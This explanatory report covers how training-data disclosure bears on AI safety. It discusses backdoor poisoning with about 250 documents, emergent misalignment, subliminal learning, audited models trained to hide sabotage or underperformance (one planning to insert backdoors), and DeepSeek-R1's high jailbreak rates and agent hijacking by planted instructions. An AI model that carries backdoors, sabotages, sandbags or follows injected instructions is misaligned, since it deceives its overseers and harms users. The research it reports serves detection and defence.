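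Questioning the models without seeing the training data was nearly useless because many of the harmful models behaved normally unless a request came in a form that only the attacker knew. The training examples let the auditor guess the form and try it. In this experiment the data were most valuable for suggesting what to test, which supports giving auditors the data and the model together.

The 1% column is fragile because each row rests on only 100 audits of harmless models. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore means a single false alarm. With one combination of tools not shown in the table, the auditor caught 4.2% of harmful models at that rate but 59.5% at the 5% rate. Some alarms about harmless models were also justified, since ordinary fine-tuning had slightly weakened their safeguards. The 5% column is steadier, but the best-equipped auditor still missed four in ten harmful models at that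 rate.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found a similar contrast in models with a hidden political loyalty. Auditors could not detect the loyalty by questioning the models unless they knew whom it favoured, but a scan of small samples of the training data flagged some of the planted examples.

### Data with effects that ordinary tests miss

The harmful material in these experiments was a sizeable part of a small dataset. Pretraining datasets are much larger, and researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data to corrupt a model. If that were true, large models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to supply more of it.

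Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed a fixed number of corrupted documents into the training text. The backdoor was harmless and made the model write gibberish after a certain phrase but behave normally the rest of the time. A hundred documents were not enough, but about 250 worked even in the largest models, which saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. When the team fine-tuned existing models, the number of corrupted examples also mattered more than their percentage of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, at a speed that depended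 on how the corrupted documents had been mixed in.

A standard test would not find such a backdoor, because its questions would not contain the phrase. This is a reason to disclose training data, but a limited one, because the corrupted documents would be hard to find. The 250 corrupted documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. If the other documents were of similar length, someone who read 100,000 documents at random would have about a 15% chance of finding even one corrupted document. To find the rest, an investigator would need to know roughly what to search for, or have software that could recognise it.

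Developers can also cause hidden faults without any attacker. In emergent misalignment, training on bad examples in one narrow area, such as insecure code or poor advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three possible remedies: diluting the bad examples, training on good ones afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model does not learn to produce it unasked.

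All three remedies helped, and models often showed no misalignment on standard tests, but the bad behaviour returned when a prompt contained certain cues. A developer who relied on those tests would conclude that the remedy had worked. Someone who knew what the bad examples looked like would have a much better idea of which cues to try.

### Data that do not look like the cause

The same research suggests that people might not be able to spot a dangerous dataset by reading it. One of the five harmless sets in the fine-tuning audits consisted of insecure code, as did one of the harmful sets, but the harmless set presented the code as educational, and models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. A reader could easily see that both sets contained insecure code, but would have to run the experiment to know that only one was dangerous.

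The starting model matters too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment affects some questions much more than others. A model's internal state before the narrow fine-tuning could partly predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. An outsider trying to anticipate a dataset's effect would therefore want the earlier weights as well as the data.

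Training on harmless data can also make a model less safe. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, trained several finished chat models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. On one standard set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the share back to about 2%. An auditor would have found nothing wrong with the chemistry material, because the problem was the absence of safety examples.

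Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained another copy, the student, on the rest. The student sometimes acquired a preference for cats, although a human reader could have found no reference to cats in its training data. Of the eight harmful datasets in the fine-tuning audits, the auditor caught the one made this way least often. When it did catch it, it often did so because of a mistaken suspicion about the wording of the prompts.

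How much this matters in practice is disputed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*) *BA*

Here *W*₀ is one of the model's original grids of weights, *B* and *A* are two much thinner grids that training adjusts, *α* sets the strength of the change, and *r*, the rank, sets the size of the add-on. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, while an add-on of rank 8 for that grid has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. Nief and colleagues argue that with so few weights to adjust, a student may be able to imitate the teacher's numbers only by taking on some of the teacher's other tendencies.

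One experiment tested whether Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B would pick up a teacher model's favourite animal from number lists the teacher had generated, using 10,000 lists for each animal. Before training, Qwen named the wolf as its favourite 8.9% of the time. After training on lists from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so 20.8% of the time with an add-on of rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect vanished when all the model's weights were trained instead of an add-on. The rank-32 figure fell to 12.9% when the instruction that normally tells the model it is Qwen was present during training but absent from the test.

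These results make subliminal learning look too fragile to be a major danger in pretraining, where developers adjust all the weights. But "artifact" is too strong a word. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains a model, so Nief and colleagues could study only open-weight models. This secrecy has left a basic question about a safety problem unanswered.

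Subliminal learning may also have occurred in a much stronger model. Anthropic trained its saboteurs on transcripts of a model following secret instructions to sabotage, with the instructions and the model's private reasoning removed. When prompted with "The next time I'm deployed", one saboteur continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors, which the auditor had not discovered during the game. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning may explain this. A simpler explanation is that the transcripts still contained acts of sabotage, from which the model could have learned what it was meant to do.

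### Whether the effects of pretraining last

Developers who withhold pretraining data might argue that the data matter little for safety because later instruction tuning and reinforcement learning determine how the model behaves. Researchers have tested this by changing the pretraining text and keeping the later training identical.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with about 9% replaced to remove most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing a difficult choice. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers tested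 the models on 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered about two-thirds of these situations, and the researchers held back the rest.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
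| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, which extended to situations they had not covered. The evidence that stories about bad AI do harm is weaker. The score rose from 45% to 51%, but a model that chose at random would score 50%, so the rise could mean that the model had become less decided rather than more inclined to misbehave. The score did not rise in the other situations.

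All four models then went through the same instruction tuning and direct preference optimization, using data from Olmo 3. The effect of the pretraining data persisted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the covered situations, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Someone who had inspected the pretraining data and found many descriptions of badly behaved AI would have wrongly predicted that this model would do worse than the ordinary one.

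Minder and colleagues varied when a model saw certain text during pretraining. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an AI model, and had another model add short comments based on it to about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments made up about 0.55% of the text. One model saw the comments throughout pretraining and the other only near the end, but both trained on exactly the same tokens overall and then had the same instruction tuning. In models with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training, the one that saw the comments from the start chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often. Late exposure worked at least as well for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

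If a developer published the training text for these two models but not its order in training, the two releases would look almost identical. An outsider would need the records of the training run to explain why the models behaved differently.

A smaller test shows that a model's answers can include material from pretraining that was absent from later training. The researchers removed every instruction-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model that had seen the article in pretraining still cited it at about a fifth of its usual rate, while a model pretrained without the comments never cited it.

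The benefit also depended on later training. The advantage in moral dilemmas did not appear when Minder and colleagues used ordinary instruction-tuning answers instead of answers written in the same spirit as the comments. Islam and Zaman cite this work to argue that an account of later training cannot replace an account of pretraining. An account of pretraining is not enough either, since nobody could have predicted how these models would behave from the pretraining text alone.

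The experiments gave conflicting results on timing. Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents in only the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit, whereas Minder and colleagues found that late exposure had no benefit on the dilemmas. The two teams used different texts and tests, so both results may be right. In Minder and colleagues' smaller models (1.7 billion parameters), the gap between early and late exposure was only about 4 points, which suggests that some effects become visible only in larger models.

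It is less clear whether such effects survive reinforcement learning, on which companies now spend a great deal of computing power, and neither team tested this. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) finds mixed evidence in studies of documents added between pretraining and post-training. In one study the effects persisted through reinforcement learning, but in another they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length.

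*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used published checkpoints to look for directions in a model's internal numbers that correspond to character traits. Shifting the numbers in such a direction strengthens the trait. The directions appeared early in pretraining, and those taken from a base model still worked on versions that had been through all the later training. The researchers repeated the finding on Apertus. It shows that post-training builds on traits formed in pretraining, but it doesn't identify which documents produced them.

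### From altered models to released ones

None of these experiments measured how often released models have faults that their data would reveal. The success rates in the audits apply to faults that researchers planted, which could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Every AuditBench model had a fault and the agent knew this, while a real auditor may be looking for a fault that does not exist. On the other hand, the researchers had trained those models not to disclose their faults. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that chose to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas theirs had been trained to underperform directly and did not need to reason about it.

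Model size also limits how far these results apply to Kimi K3. The largest model in the poisoning experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many. The number of corrupted documents needed stayed nearly constant across a twentyfold range of model sizes. That is a good reason to expect the pattern to hold for somewhat larger models, but it doesn't prove that it holds for one as large as Kimi K3. The pretraining results come from even smaller models. The subliminal learning findings generalize least well, because the effect appeared and disappeared with small changes in the set-up, and Nief and colleagues did not find it in Llama 3.1.

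Some evidence comes from models that people use. *Conditional misalignment*, which calls its own set-up small-scale and artificial, cites a 2026 study by Murray and colleagues that traced unintended behaviours in leading models to the mix of formats and styles in their training data. Researchers also traced Olmo 3's sycophancy to its preference pairs by retraining on different parts of the data.

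Disclosure is probably most useful for letting outsiders change part of a model's training and train again. Most of the experiments on pretraining relied on data or checkpoints that others had published. Minder and colleagues started from Olmo 3's pretraining text, Tice and colleagues used a public web corpus and Olmo 3's post-training data, and Souly and colleagues ran some of their tests by resuming Pythia's training from a published checkpoint. Reading the data would not have answered their questions, so they had to retrain. This took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 processor-hours per model, roughly a seventieth of what the larger Olmo 3 took. An outsider with only a model's weights can train it further, but cannot find out how it would have behaved with different pretraining data.

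## Peer review, replication and outside tests of safety claims

Most people who want to know how a developer made a model have to rely on a written account, so it matters who wrote it and whether anyone outside the company checked it. A few developers have submitted their accounts to a journal or conference, and governments, companies and research groups have tested some models themselves.

### What reviewers can check

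Peer reviewers, who are usually unpaid, look for claims that go beyond the evidence, ask for missing details and sometimes request new experiments. The authors reply and revise, and the editor decides whether to publish.

Peer reviewers rarely repeat the work they review, and they usually lack the data and computing power to retrain a large model. A reviewer can object that a filter meant to remove test questions from the training data would miss reworded ones, but usually has to trust the developer's statement that it ran the filter.

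### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025 with a preprint. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper on 17 September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. People had already downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face before the reviewed version appeared.

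In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and explained more about its training data and its safety. Much of this detail is in the long supplement to the DeepSeek-AI team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). DeepSeek also reported there for the first time that training R1 cost $294,000. It had already spent about $6 million on V3-Base, the model R1 was built on.

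DeepSeek describes the data for R1's own training fairly well. For reinforcement learning, it used 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 66,000 general requests, plus 12,000 questions aimed at making the model harmless. It also broke down the 804,745 instruction-tuning examples by subject, and almost half were mathematics. But it describes V3-Base's 14.8 trillion tokens, by far the largest part of the data, only briefly, saying that they came from plain web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English.

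Even that short description is hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* lists it alongside the company's statement that it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements. The two statements may both be true, for instance if the licensed data was e-books or was used for other models. A reviewer who asked DeepSeek which explanation was right would have received another statement, with no data to check it against.

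Media reports in January had suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, and the reviewers pressed the company about this. DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3-Base had probably picked up some of those models' answers from the web.

In an experiment described in the paper's supplement, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba had released Qwen2-Math-7B a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model came out, so it could not have learned from that model's reasoning. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version. The method can therefore work without OpenAI's reasoning, but the experiment does not show that R1 was trained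 without it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' results suggested DeepSeek would not have needed OpenAI's examples.

### Contamination

DeepSeek says it removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words or tokens with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. In its supplement, DeepSeek also admits, as few developers do, that this kind of filter misses reworded questions, so scores on benchmarks from before 2024 may be inflated.

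A better check was to test R1 on questions written after DeepSeek trained it. R1 solved 75% of a 2025 AIME paper, compared with 79.8% on the 2024 competition. The 2025 paper had only 15 questions, so the drop is less than one question. This is good evidence that R1's mathematical ability is real, and it does not depend on trusting the filter. It is much weaker evidence about the other benchmarks in the paper, including most of the safety tests, which DeepSeek did not repeat with new questions.

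### R1 with and without its filter

Readers who care about safety gained most from the section on R1's risks. DeepSeek's own chatbot service adds a safety check to the model. Software compares each user's message with a list of keywords and sends any suspicious conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which determines whether the service should withdraw the answer.

DeepSeek published the full instructions for this second step, which outsiders usually see only after a leak. Most of the 11 rules forbid things that other companies also forbid, such as hate speech and advice on making weapons. One forbids teaching people to get around network restrictions, which many people outside China would not consider unsafe.

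The company then tested R1 with and without the filter on 1,120 questions of its own, in Chinese and English. It repeated the test with jailbreaks, wordings designed to bypass a model's safety training, drawn from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o classified the answers, and DeepSeek says GPT-4o's judgements matched human judgements more than 95% of the time in a sample.

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
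|---|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model in the top row. It gave unsafe answers six times in seven when jailbroken. DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing that number, because it could have reported results only for the filtered service.

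The reviewers let stand two statements in DeepSeek's commentary that are more favourable to R1 than its results justify. The first is that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of those questions, a higher share than any other model in the comparison. The second is that open models are vulnerable to jailbreaks because they have no filter when people run them on their own machines. But Qwen2.5 is also an open-weight model and did about as well as GPT-4o, and V3, which shares a base model with R1, did far better than R1. Something in R1's later training is a likelier explanation for its weakness.

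R1 looks much safer on the standard benchmarks in the same report. DeepSeek took its scores for four of the six from HELM, an independent testing platform at Stanford, and R1 scored between 95% and 98% on all four, close to its rivals. Without its filter, the model did badly only on HarmBench, which DeepSeek ran itself, scoring 35% rather than the 89.3% it scored with the filter. DeepSeek attributed the low score to copyright, since R1 would write out song lyrics on request. The independent tests were too easy to reveal this problem, which appeared only in the harder test that DeepSeek ran itself.

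### What the review left open

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, another of the reviewers, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". But he told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model. R1's training rewards everything the model wrote on the way to a correct final answer, including dead ends, so he doubts that the written reasoning describes how the model reached its answer. The same doubt applies when an auditor reads that reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

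In the supplement's section on open weights, code and data, DeepSeek lists the weights of R1 and several smaller models, the code for running them, instructions for use and a data sample. It doesn't list the full training data, the training code, the comparisons used to train the reward models or the in-house safety questions. So outsiders can't repeat the jailbreak test exactly, though they can write their own.

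A researcher on AI governance made a similar complaint in a commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, and explained it in the post *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The complaint is that DeepSeek's paper gives the number of mathematics problems but not where they came from, how DeepSeek collected them or whether it had the right to use them. This is mostly fair, although DeepSeek names two programming-contest sites, Codeforces and AtCoder, and says how many problems it took from each. The researcher also objects in the post that the safety tests are static. DeepSeek tried thousands of jailbreaks, but they came from a fixed list, whereas a determined attacker would keep changing the wording until something worked.

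Cost is a weak reason for leaving R1's training unchecked, because a government laboratory or a group of universities could afford the $294,000 needed to repeat it. DeepSeek has released the weights of V3-Base, so they would not have to pay to train the base model again. They would still need R1's training data and code.

### Attempts to reproduce R1

Other teams began trying to reproduce R1 before *Nature* published the paper on it. By 2 February 2025, Hugging Face staff had released the first parts of *Open R1* (2025), a project to rebuild the missing pieces of DeepSeek's pipeline. They planned first to train small models on R1's answers, as DeepSeek had done. Next they would repeat the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, an earlier version that learned without example answers. Finally, they would take a base model through every stage. In May 2025 they announced that they had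 completed the small models, but they have not reported completing the other two steps on the project's page.

Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.7 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 51.3 for DeepSeek's equivalent in the same tests. It did slightly better on science and programming questions but worse on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, scoring 89.0 to DeepSeek's 93.5.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares several other projects that did similar work. The table gives results for models with 32 billion parameters, all built on versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

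| Project | Training examples | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 800,000, unpublished | 72.6 |
| AM | 1.4 million, published | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 | About 79,000, published | 73.0 |
| LIMO | 817, published | 57.1 |

Two teams matched the performance of DeepSeek's small model without its training data, but they did not reproduce R1, because their training examples contained reasoning written by R1. Any undisclosed influence on R1, such as text from OpenAI's models, could have passed to the teams' models.

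The copies may also have been trained on benchmark questions. Of the projects that Zhang and colleagues discuss, only Light-R1 and LIMO described proper efforts to remove such questions from the training examples. Light-R1's developers found that several of the other published datasets, including one from Open R1, partly overlapped with MATH-500. They could check this because the datasets were public, but nobody outside DeepSeek can run the same search on its 800,000 examples.

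*DAPO* (2025) came closer to an independent replication because its team repeated the reinforcement learning itself. The team noted that many groups had struggled to match DeepSeek's results, and suspected that the original paper had left out critical details. *DAPO* reports 50 points on the 2024 AIME with a model trained from Qwen2.5-32B, while DeepSeek had reached 47 from the same starting model with twice as many training steps. The team released its algorithm, code and data.

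Hugging Face also reran DeepSeek's tests on six of the smaller models DeepSeek had released. Most results were close. The largest difference on the AIME was for the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 63.0 instead of 70.0, but that test has only 30 problems. Hugging Face had to guess how many answers to average per question, because the January paper gave only a range of 4 to 64. Outsiders need details like this to repeat a test, and the *Nature* supplement gives the numbers for the main benchmarks, such as 64 for the AIME and 16 for MATH.

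Other teams have shown with their own data that reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason, which is the R1 paper's main scientific claim. None of this work tested DeepSeek's statements about filtering its pretraining data, and a team could fully reproduce R1's performance in mathematics without learning anything about its safety training.

### Reviewed papers on other models

R1 was the first "major" model to pass peer review only if "major" excludes well-documented models such as BloomZ and the Allen Institute's OLMo. BloomZ already had several reviewed papers. The first OLMo paper appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2024, according to the reference list of *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026). The institute followed it with a reviewed paper on OLMo 2 at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2025.

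Olmo 3 came out with a technical report that was not peer reviewed. Ettinger and colleagues write that the larger base model beats two other fully open models, Marin 32B and Apertus 70B, and comes within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and code. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but they are easier to check than the peer-reviewed claims about R1 because Olmo 3's data and code are published.

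### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta announced Llama 4 in an April 2025 blog post and published no technical report. The post reported a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard, which was enough for second place. LMArena calculates its ratings from the votes of visitors, who see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one.

Meta earned this rating with a different model from the one people could download. In the announcement, Meta had described the rated model as an experimental chat version, but many readers missed this or did not realise how different it was. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and that Meta's reading of the site's rules did not match what the site expected from developers. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the site added it.

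Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on the leaderboard. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He blamed reports of uneven quality on early problems at the services running the models.

The leaderboard result was real, but people could learn very little from it about the weights Meta was giving them. A journal reviewer would probably have asked for the released model's score. Users raised the problem within days because they had the weights and could see that the answers were different. They had no comparable way to test Al-Dahle's denial about test questions.

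### The outside reviewers of gpt-oss

OpenAI took more care with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. To see what could happen if somebody trained away the model's refusals, its researchers did so themselves. They also trained the larger model to be as good as they could make it at hacking and at biology tasks relevant to weapons. They concluded that even this version fell short of the level of danger OpenAI calls "High", and that releasing the weights would add little to what other open models could already do.

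OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method before the release, including METR and SecureBio, two organisations that assess dangerous abilities in AI models. According to OpenAI's model card, the experts saw a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and tests, and could question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

These reviewers saw more than a journal's reviewers normally would, and they saw it before the weights were public, when their objections could still have stopped the release. But OpenAI had chosen them, and no editor decided which objections the company had to answer. They also commented on OpenAI's experiment rather than running their own.

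Since the weights are public, others can now try to make gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI managed to. If they succeed, OpenAI's claim about how dangerous the model can be made was wrong. Repeated failures by capable teams would gradually make that claim more convincing. OpenAI also says it filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, but outsiders cannot test that claim this way.

### Tests by companies and governments

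Outside testers can work much faster than journals. Within two weeks of R1's release, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had attacked it with 50 prompts from HarmBench and an automated jailbreaking method, and all 50 attacks succeeded. The sample was small, but a business could have learned from it in early February about a weakness that the *Nature* supplement confirmed in September.

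The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own tests of DeepSeek's models at the end of that September. R1-0528, an updated version of R1, was the most secure DeepSeek model in the tests. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, it complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

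CAISI had an interest in the result. Its report compared American and Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented it as proof that American AI was ahead. Any filters on the American companies' services would also have counted in their favour. But DeepSeek itself reported a figure of 85.9% for R1 under jailbreaks, and it had good reason to want a lower one. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the questions and versions differed. Still, DeepSeek and a rival country's government agree that the model is easy to jailbreak, so it probably is.

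### How much a pass is worth

A little arithmetic shows why the source of a test result matters. Suppose that someone thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then learns that it passed a safety test. In this invented example, safe models pass 95% of the time, whoever does the testing. Unsafe models pass the developer's test 60% of the time and an independent test 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is safe is

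*P*(safe given pass) = *P*(pass if safe) / [*P*(pass if safe) + *P*(pass if unsafe)]

The starting odds are even, so they cancel out of the formula.

| Test | Calculation | Chance the model is safe after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's | 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) | 61% | 11% |
| Independent | 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) | 90% | 5% |

A pass on the developer's test provides little evidence. It would take about five such passes to match one pass on the independent test, and only if the five tests were unrelated, which is unlikely when one company designed them all.

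Selective reporting can make an unsafe model look safe even if every published result is accurate. If the model has a 20% chance of passing each of four independent tests and the developer publishes only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Submitting only the best-scoring variant of a model to a leaderboard has a similar effect, as does reporting results only with the safety filter switched on.

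The last column shows that a failed test is informative no matter who reports it, so DeepSeek's 85.9% is more believable than its remark about illegal behaviour. But a developer that fails its own test can choose not to publish the result, and outsiders seldom know how many tests it ran.

The most important term in the formula is how often unsafe models pass, and independent testing is only one way to lower it. The HELM benchmarks were independent, but R1's weights passed them comfortably and then failed most of the jailbreak tests. An easy test from a neutral source may be less useful than a hard one from the developer. Peer reviewers can help by insisting on a harder test or on results without the filter, but they can do little about tests that the developer ran and never mentioned.

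### The case against relying on journals

The obvious objection to journals is that they are slow. R1's review and publication took almost eight months from the model's release. A timeline in Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists other models released in those months, including Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss. DeepSeek had also updated R1 in May, so the *Nature* paper described a version that many users had already replaced. More recently, Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. A review of GLM-5 that took as long as R1's would have appeared after both of its successors.

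A company could delay releasing a model until the review was complete, as drug companies must wait for regulators. No competitive AI company is likely to do this voluntarily. But reviewers of an open-weight model have power over its release only if they finish beforehand, because the developer can't recall the weights once they are public. A critical review after release could still embarrass the developer.

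Reviewers also have less access than people often assume. The approaches compare roughly like this:

| | Journal review | Outside test of public weights | Review or audit arranged by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Months | Days or weeks | Set by the release date |
| Who picks the reviewers or testers | An editor | They pick themselves | Usually the developer |
| Can they see secret training data? | Rarely | No | If the developer agrees |
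| Do they run their own tests? | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |
| Can they prevent a release? | Only if the developer waits | No | If the developer listens |

Outside testing is better for finding out whether a particular model will help someone build a weapon or can be tricked into harmful answers, because it is quicker and testers can write questions the developer has never seen. But it shows only how a model behaves, so neither Cisco nor CAISI could say what was in V3-Base's training data or why R1 was so much easier to jailbreak than V3.

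Journals are better suited to reviewing methods than models, because methods last longer. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that R1 might have influenced almost all the research on reinforcement learning in language models during 2025. Those researchers benefited because reviewers had made DeepSeek describe its settings, its failed experiments and the weakness of its contamination filter, even though the model was eight months old by then.

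Journals could also ask for more than they did from DeepSeek. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* calls for a standard form on which developers would document where their data came from, how they cleaned them and whether they had the right to use them. The commentary itself asks for independent audits. Editors could require the form immediately, though companies might then go back to publishing blog posts. Without an audit, journals would have to trust what developers wrote on the form. But an audit would be harder to arrange, because someone would have to pay for it and DeepSeek would have to let the auditors see the data.

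## What disclosure laws have brought out so far

A journal can refuse a paper that says too little about a model's training data, but the developer can still announce the model in a blog post. Legislators have more power to compel disclosure. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, and California has required a similar disclosure since January 2026. Both laws cover open and closed models.

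### Four duties and an exemption

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act gives four duties to anyone who puts a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, on the EU market:

| Duty | Who can see the result | Does the open-source exemption remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The authorities, on request | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Yes |
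| A policy for obeying copyright law | The authorities, on request | No |
| A public summary of the training content | Everyone | No |

The technical documentation is the most relevant to safety. In it, a developer must explain how it obtained, selected and filtered its data, checked for unsuitable sources and biases, and trained and tested the model. This document goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and not to the public.

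To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. Commission guidelines add that the developer can't charge for it. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or training code, so a model with secret data can qualify, and the exemption is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition. The guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains the exemptions as recognising the value of open development. That makes sense for Olmo 3, because anyone can read its filtering code, but much less for a developer that publishes only weights, since the exemption excuses it from explaining its filters even to the regulator.

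The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the larger Olmo 3 model, this comes to 6 × 32 billion × 5.93 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, about a ninth of the threshold. Developers of much larger open-weight models may have to write the technical documentation after all.

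### The Commission's form

Developers have to write the public summary on a six-page form, which the Commission published in July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form has three sections, and the second has six parts, one for each kind of source:

| Part of the form | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| General information | Who made the model, the kinds of data and their approximate size |
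| Public datasets | The names of the large ones |
| Private datasets | Whether it licensed data or got them from third parties |
| Crawled websites | Its crawlers, the collection period and the main domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on data from its own customers |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models produced them |
| Other sources | A description |
| Data processing | How it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content |

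Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), a commentary by a think tank that had campaigned for a more demanding form, notes that the training-data summary covers every stage from pretraining to alignment. But the form has no separate section for human preference judgements, and it does not require developers to publish their annotators' guidelines.

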